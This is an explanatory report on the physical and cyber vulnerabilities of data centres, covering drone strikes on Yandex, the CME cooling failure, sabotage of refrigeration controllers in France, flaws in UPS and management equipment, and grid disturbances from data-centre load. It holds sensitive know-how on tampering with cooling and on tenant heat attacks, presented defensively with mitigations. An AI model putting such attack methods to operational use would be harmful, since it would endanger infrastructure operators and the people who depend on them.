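These ten strikes took place in less than four weeks, and the list is incomplete, since Mediasat mentions damage at several other data centres and network hubs in Kyiv in September. Any total for the year depends on what one counts. The Sberbank site was still under construction, one of the drones in Bahrain landed near a building without hitting it, and some reports count a night's attack on several providers as one event.

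### AI services, shops, payments and courts

Tom's Hardware counted at least 84 Yandex cloud services offline on the company's status page after the third strike. Fakti ICTV's *Сколько дата-центров у Яндекса* (2026) lists the types of service affected after Sasovo: computing, networks, storage, databases, security, monitoring and AI tools. Most of these are general infrastructure that AI products also need, because a chatbot relies on servers to run the model and a network to carry the reply. The New Indian Express reports lasting disruption to Alisa, Yandex's voice assistant, and to AI chatbots that handle images as well as text.

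The evidence for outages at other companies varies in quality. The property website Cian confirmed that an incident at an infrastructure partner caused its problems. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that a state-owned bus company in the Moscow region blamed the shutdown of a data centre for the loss of its online ticket sales. The pizza chain Dodo said its website and app were down, which stopped delivery and takeaway orders and purchases inside its restaurants. For the supermarket chains Magnit and Lenta, the electronics retailer M.Video and the website of Pulkovo Airport, the evidence is user complaints to outage trackers, which don't show what caused the problems.

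Reports of trouble at "major banks", such as UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*, do not name the banks. The effect on Yandex's own payment service, Yandex Pay, is better documented. Three people told NBC News that they could not access their money for days, according to NDTV's *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money*. One, a blogger in St Petersburg whose rent was due on the first day of the outage, could not pay for food for four days. Taxi drivers could not withdraw their earnings, and some people struggled to get into their homes because their digital keys had stopped working. Russia's arbitration courts, which hear commercial disputes, reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions.

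Yandex and its customers largely could not use MiroHost's remedy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* points out that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud, which can move work to another country, and that Ukraine has allies with spare capacity. Russia has cut itself off from Western services, and its partners have little to offer. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow. Russian businesses are now discussing with the government whether to build data centres in countries it considers friendly.

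### Soot in the servers

Smoke from a fire can ruin servers that the flames don't reach. The Russian-language science publication T-invariant reported that soot and other combustion products entered the server racks at the Yandex sites and caused widespread short circuits. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which summarises T-invariant's investigation, gives direct free cooling as the main reason the equipment was so vulnerable.

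A data hall cooled by chillers mostly recirculates its own air, so smoke from outside has few ways in. Direct free cooling draws in outside air, along with smoke from any nearby fire. Filters designed for dust and pollen may clog or let the finest particles through. Soot is largely carbon, which conducts electricity, so a thin layer between two contacts can cause a short circuit. Smoke from burning cables and plastics can also contain acids that keep corroding metal after the fire is out.

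An operator who notices the smoke can stop the fans and close the air intakes, but must then shut the servers down too. This is usually the better choice, because clean servers can be restarted later. Deciding in time is difficult at night during a drone attack, when the fire may already have damaged the power supply or the controls.

T-invariant's estimate that cleaning could take up to half a year is plausible for Sasovo, which houses tens of thousands of servers. If technicians had to open, clean and test 30,000 servers in six months, they would need to finish about 165 a day. However, T-invariant is the only source for the soot damage. Yandex confirmed the fire at Sasovo and damage to infrastructure at all three sites, but did not mention soot.

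### Was Russian AI set back by years?

Yandex's three supercomputers are named after Soviet and Russian scientists. According to Vedomosti's *Россия поднялась на девятую строчку в мировом рейтинге суперкомпьютеров* (2021), Yandex built them around NVIDIA A100 chips and put them into service between December 2020 and June 2021. The table lists their speed in petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second) and their places in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

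| Machine | Site | Petaflops | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 21.53 | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 16.02 | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 12.81 | 40 | 161 |

Yandex's three machines together reached 50.4 quadrillion calculations a second in the ranking. An A100 can perform at most 19.5 trillion calculations of the same kind a second, so the machines need at least about 2,600 of these chips. The real number is more likely 3,000 to 4,000, because supercomputers fall well short of their theoretical maximum. That is less than 1 per cent of the number of chips at New Carlisle a year earlier. The comparison is loose because the chips there have a different design, but the Yandex machines were small and old by the standards of 2026. They still mattered to Russia, where T-invariant counts them among the six largest supercomputers.

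T-invariant initially reported that the strikes might have put all three out of service. According to UA.News, T-invariant's later investigation described an indefinite shutdown that "critically halts" work on Yandex's language models, and said that replacing damaged A100s would take years. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian campaign group Internet Protection Society, told The New Indian Express that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Most of the experts in the same article expected repairs to take months, if not years.

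In late October Yandex contradicted the worst of these accounts, saying that the attacks had damaged none of the three machines and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). It gave no date for restarting them. Russia's digital minister said that Yandex had moved its key systems to backup sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more space, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026).

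Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, since its shares fell by more than 3 per cent on the morning after the first strike. But its claim would become embarrassing if the machines never ran again. The claim is also consistent with much of what T-invariant reported. Soot may have ruined ordinary servers in one hall and spared the supercomputers in another, and even an undamaged supercomputer cannot run without power or cooling. The claim covered only the three supercomputers, a small part of the company's roughly 150,000 servers.

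Nobody outside Yandex and the Russian authorities seems to know how bad the damage is. Oleg Shakirov, who studies cyber policy, told Politico this in an interview translated in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026). He inferred that the damage was considerable because two data centres were still switched off. He was speaking in mid-October, before Yandex's statement about the supercomputers, and a long closure is equally consistent with a decision to empty buildings that drones might hit again.

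Yandex also trains AI on the ordinary servers that handle user traffic. In September Valery Stromov, who runs the division responsible for Alisa, told Forbes that night-time traffic is about a tenth of the daytime peak, so an automatic system assigns idle servers to training in the evening and takes them back in the morning. Yandex can therefore continue some training without the supercomputers. Losing ordinary servers also slows training, because the remaining ones have more users to serve and presumably less idle time.

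Sanctions make destroyed chips harder for Russia to replace. Finding a seller is a bigger obstacle than the price, which a Russian supercomputing expert put at only $7–10 million for Chervonenkis in 2021. Russia has to import most data centre equipment, Western restrictions have made advanced chips hard to obtain since 2022, and AI developers everywhere are competing for the same supply. Sberbank, which also develops AI models, said before the strikes were over that Russian developers were six to nine months behind their American and Chinese rivals, mainly because of the shortage of imported chips. Losing a few thousand processors would therefore harm Russia more than it would the United States.

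A setback of years would therefore require that the strikes destroyed a large share of Yandex's AI chips and that Russia could not find substitutes. The second condition is fairly plausible, but the evidence for the first is weak, and Yandex denies it for its best-known machines. If Yandex is telling the truth, its AI research loses the time needed to move and restart the supercomputers, plus any training it has to give up while ordinary capacity is short. The delay is then more likely to be months than years. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) calls the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain, which is a fairer summary than the headlines about lost years.

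### Did the strikes silence Russian bots?

After the strikes, many people thought they noticed fewer pro-Russian posts on social media. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that attacks on Yandex had reduced the activity of pro-Russian bots. Cybernews' *Yandex bot traffic fell, but the troll farm story does not hold* reports that the historian Timothy Snyder, in what he called "a quick take", wrote that a lot of automated support for Donald Trump and the German party AfD seemed to depend on Russian data centres.

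The supposed proof was a chart from Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. It showed bot traffic from one of Yandex's networks falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent maximum. But Cloudflare uses "bot" for any program that sends requests to websites, while the people sharing the chart meant fake accounts that post political messages.

Most of the missing traffic came from Yandex's search engine, which sends out programs called crawlers to read and index web pages. 24 Chasa's *След ударите по „Яндекс“ руските ботове не спрели работа* reports that Cloudflare classed 99.5 per cent of requests from that network as automated and had verified 93.6 per cent of those as coming from legitimate bots. News sites were among the most affected, with far fewer visits from Yandex's crawlers.

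About 95 per cent of the requests that Cloudflare assessed from Yandex's cloud network came from bots, none of them verified, and some were scanning websites for security holes. This traffic collapsed after the strikes, but the network had supplied only about 2 per cent of all bot requests from Russia, and at least some of its users quickly found another host. One Cloudflare customer in the gambling industry saw malicious requests from Yandex's cloud drop to zero while the same activity arrived through other networks. Total Russian bot requests aimed at gambling accounts rose 1.4 per cent over the week, from 167.7 million to 170.1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches after Ukraine strikes Yandex*.

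Cloudflare also found that social media traffic from Russian addresses fell by 0.6 per cent, and that Russian bot requests to post, reply or like on one platform fell by 5.7 per cent. A drop of that size could be a small effect of the strikes or ordinary weekly variation, and is much too small to support the claim that Russia's influence campaigns had gone quiet.

These figures can't prove that the campaigns continued at full strength either. Cybernews' *Yandex data center attacks are a PR coup for Ukraine* explains that large platforms block traffic from known Russian data centres, so campaigns usually hide behind home internet connections, virtual private networks or Western cloud providers. Their posts would not appear in a count of Russian addresses, whether or not the strikes had affected them. *Après les frappes ukrainiennes contre les centres de données de Yandex*, which reproduces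 Cloudflare's report in French, says the company acknowledged that it could not conclusively rule out a link without data from elsewhere.

The original claim is unlikely because operators who avoid Russian addresses to hide have little reason to run their accounts from Yandex. UA.News' *Cloudflare found no evidence that Russian influence operations stopped* reports that Olga Belogolova, who used to oversee Meta's policy on influence operations, says such networks are usually not hosted on Yandex. Social media companies could test the claim better than Cloudflare can by checking whether accounts they had already linked to Russian campaigns posted less after 8 October.

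## What happens when cooling fails or is tampered with

A cooling failure can stop a data centre even when its building, servers and power supply are intact. On 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME halted its markets for more than ten hours, which stopped trading in contracts on oil, gold, currencies, interest rates and share indices from Tokyo to London.

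The failure began with an incorrect change to how the cooling plant was running, not with an attack. An intruder might try to make the same kind of change.

### How the cooling failed at Aurora

Both companies blame human error. CME Group, in its list of market disruptions for 2025, describes "a critical cooling failure caused by human error". CyrusOne said staff and contractors had failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The towers release heat by evaporating water, and water left in them can freeze. The site never lost power, but CyrusOne said the mistake overloaded the cooling system, presumably because the towers could no longer release all the heat from the chillers.

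The trouble built up slowly. Workers made the mistake on 26 November, when they switched the cooling towers to a new operating mode for the cold, according to Bloomberg's reporting on a confidential analysis of the outage (Carrier Management, 2025). Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first told its clients of a problem at 4:19 a.m. local time on 27 November. CME announced that its markets had halted in a one-line notice at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later. The 12 hours in Bloomberg's title apparently run only to the opening of the evening session.

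CME said the first repairs "further exacerbated the problem" and eventually caused several chillers to fail. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report that the temperature inside passed 100 °F (38 °C). The cold weather outdoors did not help because the equipment that should have carried the heat outside had failed.

Operators install spare chillers in case one breaks down. At Aurora, several chillers failed from a common cause, so the spares gave less protection than they seemed to. Within days, CyrusOne said it had installed "additional redundancy to the cooling systems", according to Insurance Journal (2025). It later rewrote its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training. Those changes probably matter more than extra chillers, because a wrong procedure could disable the new chillers along with the old ones.

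The site was about twenty years old and did not automate some critical functions. Industry executives told Bloomberg that automatic controls could have overridden the workers' mistakes. That is probably true, but automation also gives an intruder on the network more to control.

### Why CME did not switch to its backup site

CME had a second data centre in the New York area and a plan for moving there. It decided against the move because its information suggested the outage would be brief. Carrier Management reports that CME could not transfer trading seamlessly and that the recovery plan was complex.

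An exchange is harder to move than a website. It has to keep a single list of outstanding orders, and if the two sites had different records of which trades had gone through, the losses could be worse than those from a halt. Trading firms also keep their own computers close to the exchange's, so they would have had to reconnect to New York.

Waiting can therefore look right at every moment and still turn out badly. Suppose switching takes three hours and the engineers expect to finish repairs in one. The exchange should wait. If the engineers still expect to need one more hour an hour later, the same reasoning leads the exchange to wait again, and this can repeat all night. Amazon's forecasts for its damaged zone in Bahrain slipped in a similar way. An operator can protect itself by setting a deadline in advance and switching once it passes, whatever the latest forecast.

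Data centre operators often promise 99.999 per cent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so a ten-hour outage uses up more than a century's allowance.

The halt also affected organisations with no equipment in Aurora. The Malaysian exchange runs its derivatives trading on CME's platform and could not reopen that day, although it settled existing contracts as normal, according to its statement in Markets Media. *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reports that currency dealers who base their prices on CME's futures lost that reference, and at least one withdrew its prices. A service may depend on a data centre only for a data feed, which makes the dependence easy to overlook.

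CME calls the effect on its business limited and not material. The consequences for CyrusOne included a pause in a planned $1.3 billion bond sale. CME had further major outages in January and February 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026).

### How quickly the heat builds up

If the cooling plant stops removing the servers' heat while the pumps keep running, the heat collects in the coolant. The temperature then rises at a rate of

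heating rate = *P* / (*m* × *c*),

where *P* is the power that the servers draw in watts, *m* is the mass of coolant in kilograms and *c* is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. For water, *c* is about 4,186 joules.

If servers draw one megawatt and their cooling loop holds 5,000 kilograms of water, the water warms by 1,000,000 / (5,000 × 4,186) = 0.048 °C a second, or about 2.9 °C a minute, once heat stops leaving the loop. If the water normally enters the servers at 30 °C and they can accept 45 °C, the 15 °C margin lasts a little over five minutes.

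The table changes one or two of these invented figures at a time.

| Situation | Heat left in the water | Mass of water | Rise per minute | Time to use up 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling stops completely | 1 MW | 5,000 kg | 2.9 °C | 5 minutes |
| Servers halve their power | 0.5 MW | 5,000 kg | 1.4 °C | 10 minutes |
| Plant still removes 80 per cent of the heat | 0.2 MW | 5,000 kg | 0.6 °C | 26 minutes |
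| Loop includes a large storage tank | 1 MW | 50,000 kg | 0.3 °C | 52 minutes |
| One dense AI rack on a small loop of its own | 0.227 MW | 100 kg | 33 °C | 28 seconds |

A large chiller that has tripped can take several minutes to restart, and an engineer may need five minutes to reach the plant room and find the fault. Some operators therefore keep a tank of cold water to maintain cooling in the meantime, much as a UPS maintains power.

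The calculation leaves out several factors. Pipes, server cases and walls also absorb heat, which slows the rise. Many liquid-cooled racks still pass part of their heat to the air, so the water receives less than the full load. Antifreeze lowers the coolant's specific heat slightly and speeds the rise. Water does not warm evenly, so the rack at the end of a loop may overheat while the average temperature still looks safe.

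The most important omission is pump failure. If the pumps stop, the 5,000 kilograms of water no longer protect the chips, because each chip heats only the small amount of water in the metal plate above it. A powerful chip then has to slow down or switch off within seconds.

Air-cooled halls are usually less densely packed and give operators more time to respond. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, the chilled water supply to a computer room failed at about 11 a.m. on 15 June 2021. *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021) reports that monitoring software began shutting down servers to protect them at about 1 p.m., roughly two hours later.

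### How servers slow down and shut off

Processors contain temperature sensors. As a chip nears its temperature limit, often between 80 and 100 °C, its built-in controls reduce the clock speed and the voltage, which is called throttling. The power a chip uses for computing is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so cutting both by 20 per cent reduces that power, and the heat it produces, to about half (0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51).

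Throttling happens automatically and can give the operator more time, as the second row of the table shows. But in AI training, throttling a few hot GPUs can slow thousands of others.

If the temperature keeps rising, a separate circuit cuts power to the chip. This protects the hardware but gives the software no time to save its work. A training run loses all progress since its last checkpoint, and a database may have to repair half-finished changes when it restarts. Operators therefore try to stop the least urgent jobs, then shut down the rest in order, before the circuit cuts the power.

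Before the heat could damage the equipment, Brookhaven's software shut down all the servers in the room that processed data for ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at the European laboratory CERN, along with a large part of a shared pool. Engineers repaired the water supply by about 2:30 p.m. and restarted the servers once the temperature had settled.

These protections are the main reason a cooling failure usually interrupts service rather than damaging hardware. If the reports are right, the soot at Yandex's sites was more destructive. The protections are not perfect, though. Disk drives and batteries tolerate less heat than processors, and repeated overheating shortens the life of most electronics.

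### The attack on refrigeration in France

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, intruders changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets. Freezers periodically warm their cooling coils to melt the ice on them, and the intruders set the temperatures for this defrosting far too high. This ruined large quantities of food and started at least 15 fires, according to *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by the French government's Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber.

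The manager of a supermarket in Normandy arrived to find his freezers at 40 °C and a ventilator in the fish cold room at 70 °C. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that he had the equipment running again the same day but threw away €3,000 worth of food. Two supermarkets in the Alsatian town of Haguenau lost €270,000 of stock between them, according to the French broadcaster BFMTV, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*.

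The controllers were connected to the internet so that contractors could monitor temperatures remotely. Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of them, told AFP that most were old products that "no longer receive software or security updates" (Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, 2026). Danfoss said it had long advised supermarkets to replace them. A supermarket has little reason to replace a controller that still keeps the food cold, so such equipment can stay in service for years after its maker stops fixing security flaws.

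A second wave of attacks on 1 and 2 November hit retailers in Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Portugal and several other countries, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026). Someone also tampered with cold stores at three French blood service sites.

France blames the first wave on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026), France based this on traces of Farsi in the attackers' material, their tools, and infrastructure they had used to scout other industrial equipment. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Iran routinely denies such operations. But the unit had already claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April, under one of its online names. If France is right,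 the Revolutionary Guards, who sent drones against Amazon's data centres, also have people who know how to sabotage cooling remotely.

### How much of this would work in a data centre?

The method applies in part to data centres, because their cooling controllers also follow whatever setpoints they hold, and outside contractors often need access to them. Many sites use the same few makes of controller, so one flaw can expose many buildings.

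A data centre is better defended against tampering with its cooling than a supermarket is at night. Large sites have staff on duty at all hours, and the servers have temperature sensors that do not depend on the cooling controls. Processors also slow down and switch off when they overheat. An attack that would spoil a supermarket's frozen food would therefore probably cause an outage at a data centre, with little lasting damage if staff regained control of the cooling plant quickly.

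False readings would make it harder to notice a cooling attack in time. At a conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Claroty demonstrated that a compromised Danfoss controller could stop cooling while displaying false temperatures. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) reports that the attackers in France also disabled automatic alerts. They cannot have disabled them everywhere, because a monitoring team warned the manager in Normandy early that morning.

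The remedy is a temperature cut-off with its own sensor, wired directly to the equipment it protects. The cut-off then still works even if an intruder controls the building management system and falsifies the display. A faulty cut-off can itself cause an outage, so engineers often use three sensors and require two to agree. An independent limit on the heaters would presumably also have prevented some of the fires in France.

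Operators can also keep cooling controls off the internet altogether. After the attacks, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged operators to do this with industrial refrigeration controllers. Poireault (2026), in *France*, reported that the number of Danfoss controllers in France visible from the internet had fallen by 71 per cent by 15 October. So owners were able to disconnect most of them within days, and could have done so before the attack.

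A data centre should keep its cooling controls on a separate network from its office computers and its customers' servers. Otherwise, an employee who opens a malicious email attachment may give an intruder a route to the chillers. Contractors still need access to the controls, and the usual compromise is a single guarded entry point that staff open only while the contractors are working.

### Known flaws in the equipment

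Researchers have found serious flaws in nearly every kind of equipment that supports a data centre's servers, and manufacturers have fixed most of those that became public. A fix protects only the customers who install it, and manufacturers do not issue fixes for products they have abandoned.

Claroty's researchers found three flaws in a current Danfoss cooling controller and 23 in one from Copeland, an American maker of refrigeration equipment. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* reports that Danfoss fixed its three flaws with new software. It has not been established that the attackers in France used any of these flaws, and the fix would not have helped the shops whose older controllers no longer received updates.

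In March 2022 the security company Armis described three flaws in a widely used line of uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) from APC, a Schneider Electric brand. Armis used them in its laboratory to make a device burn out remotely. Schneider Electric issued fixes, and Armis knew of no attack that had used the flaws. Later that month, CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that intruders were already getting into various internet-connected UPS devices, often through default passwords that the owners had never changed.

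In August 2023 the security company Trellix reported four flaws in data centre management software from CyberPower and five in a power distribution unit from Dataprobe. An intruder who exploited the flaws could have switched off equipment connected to these products. Both manufacturers released fixes before Trellix published its findings, and Trellix knew of no malicious use.

**Server management.** Most servers contain a small computer, the baseboard management controller, that works even when the server is switched off. Technicians use it to restart machines and adjust fans remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium described a flaw in a widely used brand of controller software that let an intruder take control without a password. The developer released a fix, but in June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA gave no details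 of the victims, so there is no public evidence that anyone used it to overheat servers.

Attackers have also locked people out of building management systems. In 2021 intruders disabled about three quarters of the automation devices in a German office building and set a password that prevented the engineers from reprogramming them, according to Limes Security, the Austrian company that helped recover the system. Staff had to turn the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

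Data centres need the same fallback for their cooling. If staff can start pumps, open valves and set fan speeds by hand, they can disconnect a compromised control system and keep the hall cool while others repair it. Staff also need practice, since the workers at Aurora had direct access to the plant but their first attempts to fix it made the failure worse.

### Has a cyberattack ever disabled a data centre's cooling?

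As of late November 2026, no cyberattack has been publicly confirmed to have disabled a data centre's cooling. The closest confirmed cases are the European attacks on refrigeration outside data centres, and the intrusions into UPS and server-management equipment, which caused no reported loss of cooling.

There are reasons to think such attacks really are rare. Criminals can make money more reliably by stealing or encrypting data, and a government at war may prefer a drone strike, whose effects are easier to predict and can last for months. Attacking a cooling system also requires knowing the particular plant, and the servers' own protections limit the damage.

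The lack of a known case is still only weak evidence that none has happened. Operators often keep their analyses of outages confidential, and the details of the failure at Aurora are public largely because Bloomberg saw such an analysis. If a hall overheats after someone changes a setpoint, it looks the same from outside whether that person was an engineer who made a mistake or an intruder. Operators can tell the two apart only if they log every command where an intruder cannot alter the record.

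### Heat from a neighbour's servers

A tenant may be able to overheat a shared data centre without breaking into anything. At a colocation site, several companies install their own servers in one hall and share its power and cooling. The operator limits each tenant's electricity use and sizes the cooling to match.

Zhihui Shao, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren explain in *Heat Behind the Meter* (2021) how a malicious tenant could get round such a limit. Some servers contain batteries, and a server that runs on its battery and the mains together can produce more heat than the electricity meter shows. For example, a tenant drawing 1 kilowatt from the mains and 1 kilowatt from batteries adds 2 kilowatts of heat, while the operator bills and plans for 1. If the cooling has little capacity to spare, the hall warms up and the other tenants' servers slow down or stop.

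Shao and colleagues tested the idea with a prototype and with simulations of a small 8-kilowatt site. They studied single attacks meant to cause an outage and repeated attacks meant to slow the neighbours' servers. The attacker has to recharge the batteries between attacks and does best when the neighbours are busy, so the researchers used a learning program to time the attacks.

The threat looks much smaller at a large site. A few extra kilowatts can overheat an 8-kilowatt room, but overheating a hall that uses several megawatts would take so many batteries that staff would almost certainly notice them. The largest AI sites also tend to have a single tenant, which has no reason to overheat its own servers.

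Cloud customers can choose what their rented servers do, including running jobs that strain the cooling. In *Reduced Cooling Redundancy* (2018), Xing Gao and colleagues found that, in data centres kept warm to save energy, deliberately demanding computing jobs could heat the servers running them and the machines nearby, and in the worst case could overwhelm the cooling. Running a hall warm saves electricity but leaves less margin before it overheats.

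Both papers describe experiments and simulations, and neither reports an attack on a working data centre. The defences are fairly simple. An operator can spread heavy jobs across the hall, cap the power of individual servers and inspect the equipment that tenants bring in. It can also use airflow and the rise in air temperature to measure the heat leaving each tenant's racks, and compare that with the tenant's metered electricity use. If the racks give off more heat than the electricity can account for, they must have another source of energy.

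## How a data centre's power draw can harm the grid

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Over the next minute and a half, demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts. The data centres' own equipment had detected a disturbance and switched the buildings to backup power, most of them at the same moment.

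The servers kept running and the data centres were unharmed, but the grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more supply than demand.

### How brief voltage dips removed 1,500 megawatts

The fullest account is the January 2025 *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids.

The broken arrester let current escape from the line. Breakers at both ends detected this fault and disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Most faults on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, last only a moment, so the breakers then reconnect the line automatically. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection sent current into it again and lowered the voltage in the area to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal, until the line shut down for good. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. The longest dip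 lasted 66 milliseconds, and all six together lasted about a third of a second.

At each dip the data centres' UPS systems took over from the grid, as they should. What happened next depended on the equipment:

- Battery systems typically return the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
- Rotary systems bridge the gap with a heavy flywheel while a diesel engine starts. They then stay on the engine, usually until someone switches them back by hand.
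- Some sites have controls that count dips. After a set number, typically three in one minute, the controls move the site to backup power and keep it there until someone reconnects it.

At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's repeated reconnection and the controls that counted the dips. Both worked as intended, but nobody had designed them to work together.

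Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems for Amazon but writes in a personal capacity, attributes the sites' similar reactions to shared designs and cautious settings in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Operators copied designs from campus to campus and chose cautious settings because a needless switch to batteries costs them almost nothing, while a rack losing power can be very expensive. Thousands of devices with nearly identical settings then responded to the same dip, in a common-cause failure that was unusual because every device worked properly.

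### Why supply and demand must match

A power grid stores hardly any electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment. The large generators all turn in step, and in North America their speed makes the current alternate 60 times a second, or 60 hertz.

If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the grid's spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If demand suddenly vanishes, the turbines keep supplying the same power at first, so the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Automatic governors then reduce the turbines' power until supply and demand match again. If the frequency moves too far in either direction, protection systems disconnect generators to prevent damage, which can worsen the imbalance and cause a blackout.

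A simple formula gives the approximate change:

frequency change = lost load / frequency response,

where the frequency response is the imbalance, in megawatts, that would shift the frequency by one hertz. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. NERC's review gives no figure for the response, but these measurements imply one of 1,500 / 0.047, or about 32,000 megawatts per hertz.

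One event can't both supply this figure and test it. A second event in the same area makes a test possible.

### The larger repeat in July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled a transmission line in northern Virginia, and 2,970 megawatts of data centre load switched to backup power. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that the network voltage then rose too high. The high voltage caused a second group of data centres, with a load of 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect.

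PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. The two waves add up to slightly more than that, perhaps because some of the first wave had already returned. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) calls this the largest load transfer PJM has experienced. The losses in July 2024 and in a similar event in February 2025 were about 1,500 megawatts each.

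McLaughlin reported for Reuters that people could feel the voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago. *Three Points on One Interconnection*, by the blogger kilovar1959, includes a home monitor's trace of the frequency jumping to almost 60.1 hertz. The table compares this jump with the one predicted from the 2024 response.

| Loss of load | Megawatts | Estimated rise (hertz) | Measured rise (hertz) |
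|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1,500 | Used to work out the response | 0.047 |
| July 2026, first wave | 2,970 | 0.09 | Almost 0.1 |
| July 2026, both waves | 3,800 | 0.12 | Almost 0.1 |
| All large computing sites in PJM's area | 10,000 | 0.31 | Has not happened |

The estimate for the first wave is close to the measurement. The estimate for both waves is a little high, possibly because governors had already begun to reduce generation before the second group disconnected.

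The agreement is partly luck. The 2024 load also disconnected in steps. If only the 1,260 megawatts lost at the third dip caused the peak, the response was closer to 27,000 megawatts per hertz, and the first estimate for 2026 rises to 0.11 hertz. The response also changes with which generators are running. Engineers normally calculate it from the frequency a little after the peak, so the figure of 32,000 megawatts per hertz is not comparable with official ones. The formula still gives the right order of magnitude.

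NERC judged the 2024 rise too small to cause concern, and the 2026 rise was only about twice as large. The last row of the table is more worrying because the load is growing. PJM (2026) puts the load from large computing sites in its area at around 10,000 megawatts and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030.

The sudden loss of a large load may cause voltage problems sooner than frequency problems. Much less current flows through the surrounding lines, and the local voltage rises. In 2024 it reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors that normally support the voltage when demand is heavy. In 2026 the high voltage caused a second group of data centres to disconnect, which would have raised it further. The disconnections stopped there, but they could continue in an area with more sites sensitive to high voltage.

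Data centres can also endanger the grid when they reconnect. If thousands of megawatts of demand return at once, a surplus of power turns into a shortage within seconds, and power stations have to cover it. The reconnection in 2024 caused no significant problems, but NERC recommends that agreements with large customers limit how quickly they may reconnect.

Neither event caused a blackout. In 2026 PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and NERC's standard allows 30. PJM wrote in August that there had been no significant effect on the grid's reliability, but in November it described the transfers as "serious threats" to reliability and safety. Both statements may be fair, since the first is about the outcome and the second is about the risk, although PJM made the second when it was asking for new rules.

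### Rules for large loads

Engineers say a data centre "rides through" a short disturbance if it stays connected. American rules have long required power stations to do this in some form, but they treated data centres as ordinary customers.

NERC began with voluntary measures. It set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), and in September 2025 sent recommendations to the companies that run the grid. Their replies showed that they knew little about these customers. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC looked at 33,282 megawatts of operating data centres and found that planners' models could not predict how 77 per cent of it would behave in a disturbance. Without those predictions, planners can't work out which line failures would make data centres disconnect from the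 grid at the same time.

In May 2026 NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. It calls on grid companies to collect each site's UPS settings, study which faults could disconnect a large load, install fault recorders and agree on a direct way of contacting the site's operators. It also asks them, where possible, to test new sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are running. The companies had to report their progress by August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

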